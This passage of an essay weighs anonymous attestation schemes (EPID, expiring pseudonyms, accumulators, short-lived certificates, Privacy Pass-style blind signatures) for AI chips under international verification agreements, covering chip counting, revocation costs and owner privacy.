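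### Hiding the workload or hiding the chip

Proposals for verifying AI agreements discuss confidentiality at length, but mostly the confidentiality of the workload. Baker and colleagues want to protect models, data and code. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes hardware that automatically checks compliance with rules so that developers don't have to share details of their models with auditors.

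Confidential computing can hide a workload without hiding the chip. The inspectorate and the state agree on a test program, the state runs it on its model inside protected hardware, and only a signed result leaves that hardware. The inspectorate never sees the model but can tell which chip signed the result. EPID in SGX instead hid the machine but revealed to IAS which program the customer was checking.

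Most of these proposals assume that each chip has its own identity or leave the question open. *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, by Ammann and Dalrymple, aims to keep model weights and training data private, but its chips would attest with a "physically unclonable private key", which belongs to one chip. In *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, Gloria Z (2026) hopes to build AI oversight on commercial products that protect users' data. The vendor of the hardware behind those products certifies that the signing key uniquely identifies the chip.

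*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) catalogues 20 mechanisms from research published between 2022 and 2026. One is a registry that would track each chip by its unique identifier from manufacture to destruction. Neither Ammann and Dalrymple's design nor any of the 20 mechanisms, as Ansari describes them, specifies an anonymous signature. The idea has evidently had little attention, though someone may have proposed it outside this literature.

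Some proposals would limit what a chip reveals about itself. Scher and Thiergart (2024) note in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that a chip attesting to its location might disclose only the general area. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) promise in *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that their hardware would never report to anyone without the owner's permission and review, and they expect it could work with no outside connection. Baker and colleagues say that a registry of individual chips would help but is not strictly necessary. An anonymous signature would be compatible with all three positions.

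### Counting chips without following them

Many agreements would depend on counting chips, which an inspectorate could not do if it could not tell them apart. Baker and colleagues' framework requires inspectors to check that declared chips have no large undeclared uses and that nobody has large undeclared clusters. With fully unlinkable signatures, a few chips could produce signatures that appear to come from many.

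Pseudonyms that expire would allow counting. Lueks, Alpár and colleagues designed such a scheme for national identity cards in *Fast Revocation of Attribute-Based Credentials for Both Users and Verifiers*. They divide time into short epochs, and the signer derives the base B from the epoch and the verifier's name. The pseudonym K = B^f works like EPID's name-base pseudonym, except that it changes every epoch.

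The signer has to compute B itself. If a dishonest verifier supplied the bases, it could pick a fixed base B₀ and send B₀^x, with a new random x each time. The signer would return B₀^(xf), and the verifier could remove the exponent x to recover B₀^f, which would be the same every time.

With an epoch of one day, a site that declares 10,000 chips should produce 10,000 different pseudonyms each day. If it produces 9,600, the inspectorate knows that 400 chips are missing or have not attested. All the pseudonyms change the next day, so the inspectorate can count the chips again but cannot tell whether they are the same ones.

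This secrecy would also hide a violation. A state could move 400 declared chips to a secret site and replace them with 400 it had bought secretly, and the count would stay at 10,000. With certificates, the inspectorate would see 400 unfamiliar chips and could ask what had happened to the old ones. To catch this kind of evasion, the treaty sketched in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) would require states to give every advanced AI chip a unique identifier and report its location.

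Rivals could keep the identifiers and still limit who sees them. Baker and colleagues describe computing clusters, secured by both sides, that take in a lot of information but release very little, such as a finding that a state has complied. They add that such technology could protect declarations of ownership as well as use. Each state could send its chips' certificates to such a cluster, which would compare them with the previous day's list and report only unexplained changes. If both sides trusted the cluster, this would protect information about the fleet from the rival without anonymous signatures, so a demand for secrecy about chips is not necessarily a demand for something like EPID.

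### Revocation without long lists

Expiring pseudonyms also let revocation work with much less computation, which was the purpose of Lueks and colleagues' design. Belgium, a country of just over ten million people, had revoked more than 375,000 credentials in its identity card system. With a signature revocation list of that length, an EPID signer would need more than 1.1 million exponentiations to produce one signature.

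In Lueks and colleagues' scheme, a revocation authority keeps the secret fᵢ of every revoked signer. At the start of each epoch, it computes B^fᵢ for each secret and sends the results to the verifier, which only has to check whether K is among them. A longer list adds almost no work for the verifier and none for the signer. The verifier never receives fᵢ, so it cannot identify the signer's signatures from other epochs, whereas with EPID's private-key list it could.

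The authority needs to know fᵢ, however, and a thief who has extracted a key will not hand it over. Lueks and colleagues therefore add an escrow agent that stores every signer's secret from the beginning. Given a suspect pseudonym, the agent tries the stored secrets until one matches. For a fleet of 100,000 chips, that takes at most 100,000 exponentiations per revocation, and the chips do no extra work. But the agent can trace every chip at any time. Two rival states are unlikely to trust each other to run it, although they could split each secret in two so that tracing a chip required both states.

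Accumulators also avoid long lists. An accumulator condenses a set of members into one short value, and each member holds a witness to prove that it belongs. In one common design, every member has its own prime x, and the authority publishes V, a base raised to the product of all the primes. A member's witness W is the same base raised to the product of everyone else's primes, so W^x = V. The member proves in zero knowledge that it knows such a W and x. To revoke a member, the authority removes its prime from the product and publishes the new V.

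Every honest member must then update its witness. *Scalable Group Signatures with Revocation* counts this as a drawback, because the work can grow in proportion to the number of revoked members. An AI chip could handle this work. With 100 signatures on an EPID revocation list, a chip that attested hourly would do 7,200 extra exponentiations a day. With an accumulator, it would have to update its witness only once for each revocation.

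Revocation with an accumulator requires little work from the chips, but the authority must still know which member to remove. Jeudy and Sanders point out that a verifier cannot tell from an anonymous signature alone which member made it, so somebody needs the power to identify signers. Brickell and Li rejected that power when they designed EPID. An accumulator therefore does not replace EPID's ability to ban a signer that nobody can identify.

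Short-lived certificates need no revocation list, because the issuer can stop renewing a suspect chip's credentials and the last one soon expires. Jeudy and Sanders describe revoking every key in a system and issuing new ones as an extreme measure for emergencies. Weekly certificates make this routine, which is practical if issuing a certificate is automatic and requires few resources.

Android phones already work this way. Manufacturers used to install the same attestation key on every phone in a batch of at least 100,000, with the same drawback as the batch keys in security keys. Google then introduced remote key provisioning, which was optional in Android 12 and required for new phones with Android 13. The phone generates fresh attestation keys and uses a permanent identity to request certificates for them. Google's servers check that identity and return short-lived certificates. Each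 app sees a different attestation key, so two apps cannot use the keys to tell that they are on the same phone.

Google sees a phone's permanent identity when the phone asks for certificates. Google says it cannot connect that identity to the new attestation keys, because the server that checks the identity has no access to the keys. Owners have to trust Google on this, since the protection depends on how Google runs its servers and they cannot verify it.

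Privacy Pass, which the Internet Engineering Task Force standardised in 2024, replaces some of this trust with mathematics. It lets a person show a website that they have already passed a check, such as proving that their device is genuine. Apple uses it to spare people CAPTCHAs. In the version based on RSA signatures, the issuer has a public exponent e and a secret exponent d, and the device obtains a token in three steps:

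1. The device turns a random token into a number m, picks a random number r, and sends the issuer m · r^e.
2. Once an attester has confirmed that the device is genuine, the issuer raises what it received to the power d, which gives m^d · r.
3. The device divides by r. This leaves m^d, an ordinary signature on a number the issuer never saw.

Anyone can check the token with the issuer's public key, but the issuer cannot tell which request it came from. The attester knows the device, so the person still has to trust it not to compare times and network addresses with the website. The person also needs assurance that the issuer uses the same key for everyone, since it could recognise the tokens of anyone it gave a special key.

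Nvidia could adapt this to attestation by having each GPU generate a new signing key every week and get Nvidia's blind signature on the public half. The GPU's firmware would have to ensure that the private half never left the chip. Nvidia would change its own signing key weekly so that old signatures expired. Even if it kept every record, Nvidia would know only which GPUs had collected a signature, not which key each was using. This would answer the objection that short-lived certificates require trust in Nvidia's record-keeping, and the GPU would not need group signatures.

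| Method | What stops a revoked chip | Who could trace an honest chip |
|---|---|---|
| EPID's signature list | It cannot prove that it did not make a listed signature | Nobody, unless someone lists one of its signatures |
| Accumulator | It cannot update its witness | Whoever has the power to unmask signers |
| Expiring pseudonyms | The verifier finds its pseudonym on a list | The verifier, within one epoch; the escrow agent, at any time |
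| Short-lived certificates, as on Android | The issuer refuses to renew its certificate | The issuer, if it connects its records |
| Blind signatures, as in Privacy Pass | The attester refuses to approve it | The attester and the verifier together, from times or addresses |

### A fleet of 100,000 chips

Even EPID's own revocation lists might be practical for AI chips. For example, a fleet of 100,000 chips might have a revocation list of 100 signatures, or one for every 1,000 chips. The maker could put the whole fleet in one group, or divide it into 100 groups of 1,000 chips, each with one listed signature. The table uses Brickell and Li's operation counts for unbatched proofs and the upper limits on signing time from their slides.

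| | One group of 100,000 | 100 groups of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Listed signatures in each group | 100 | 1 |
| Exponentiations for the chip to sign | 304 | 7 |
| Exponentiations to verify, plus one pairing | 203 | 5 |
| Longest expected signing time | 1.02 seconds | 0.03 seconds |
| Anonymity set | 100,000 chips | 1,000 chips |

Dividing the fleet reduces the computation needed for signing by a factor of about 43 and makes the anonymity set 100 times smaller. If all 100 listed signatures came from one group, chips in that group would need 304 exponentiations and all the others would need four, so the average would still be seven.

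Splitting AI chips into smaller groups would hardly save enough signing time to justify the lost privacy. A chip that attests once an hour and takes a second to do it spends less than 0.03 per cent of its time signing, so the owner could keep the single large group. That would change if a cheap physical attack put tens of thousands of signatures on the revocation list, since each attestation would take up to 100 seconds with 10,000 entries.

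A quantum-resistant version is also much closer to being practical than the 836-megabyte signatures of 2019 suggested. Jeudy and Sanders's lattice scheme produces signatures of about 170 kilobytes with ten listed signatures and 5.3 megabytes with 1,000. At that rate, a chip in the single group would send roughly 640 kilobytes, and a chip in one of the small groups would send about 120 kilobytes. Jeudy and Sanders have not implemented the scheme, so its speed is unknown.

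Their security proof also covers revocation lists written by a dishonest verifier, which earlier quantum-resistant versions of EPID did not allow for. Two rival states could therefore each keep their own list, without a revocation manager that both trusted. But a chip would have to refuse to sign if the list contained one of its own signatures, so a state could still trace a chip with a made-up list, as with ordinary EPID.

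### When everyone knows whose chips they are

An anonymity set of 100,000 chips offers little privacy if one company owns them all. Baker and colleagues observed that by early 2025, frontier AI development was already approaching the scale of hundreds of thousands of chips. A single developer could therefore own the entire group in the illustration. EPID would hide which chip signed, but the group number would identify the developer.

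Small groups make this worse if the maker fills them in production order. With groups of 1,000, a buyer that received 50,000 chips in one delivery would own about 50 whole groups, and anyone who knew about the delivery could recognise signatures from those chips. Unless all the chips had the same owner, the maker could reduce this problem by assigning them to groups at random. A buyer that owned a fifth of all the chips would then own about 200 in each group, and a signature would reveal little about who owned the chip.

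Network addresses can also identify the owner, because an attestation normally arrives from the data centre's own address. Gloria Z warns that the timing and volume of traffic can expose the users of a private AI service, and suggests that relays might help. A relay could hide a data centre's address too, but it would add delay and make the chip appear farther away in a location check. Owners that have to prove where their chips are therefore cannot easily hide their addresses this way.

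These objections weaken the case for anonymity more in the cloud market than in a treaty. A cloud customer already knows which company it is renting from, so a GPU's certificate tells it little more. A treaty inspectorate also knows who owns the chips, but the owner may still want to hide transfers and replacements. Daily pseudonyms would hide replacements, but they wouldn't hide a transfer if the inspectorate counted each site separately, because one site would lose 400 chips as another gained them. To keep transfers secret, the two states would have to accept a national total instead of a count for each site.
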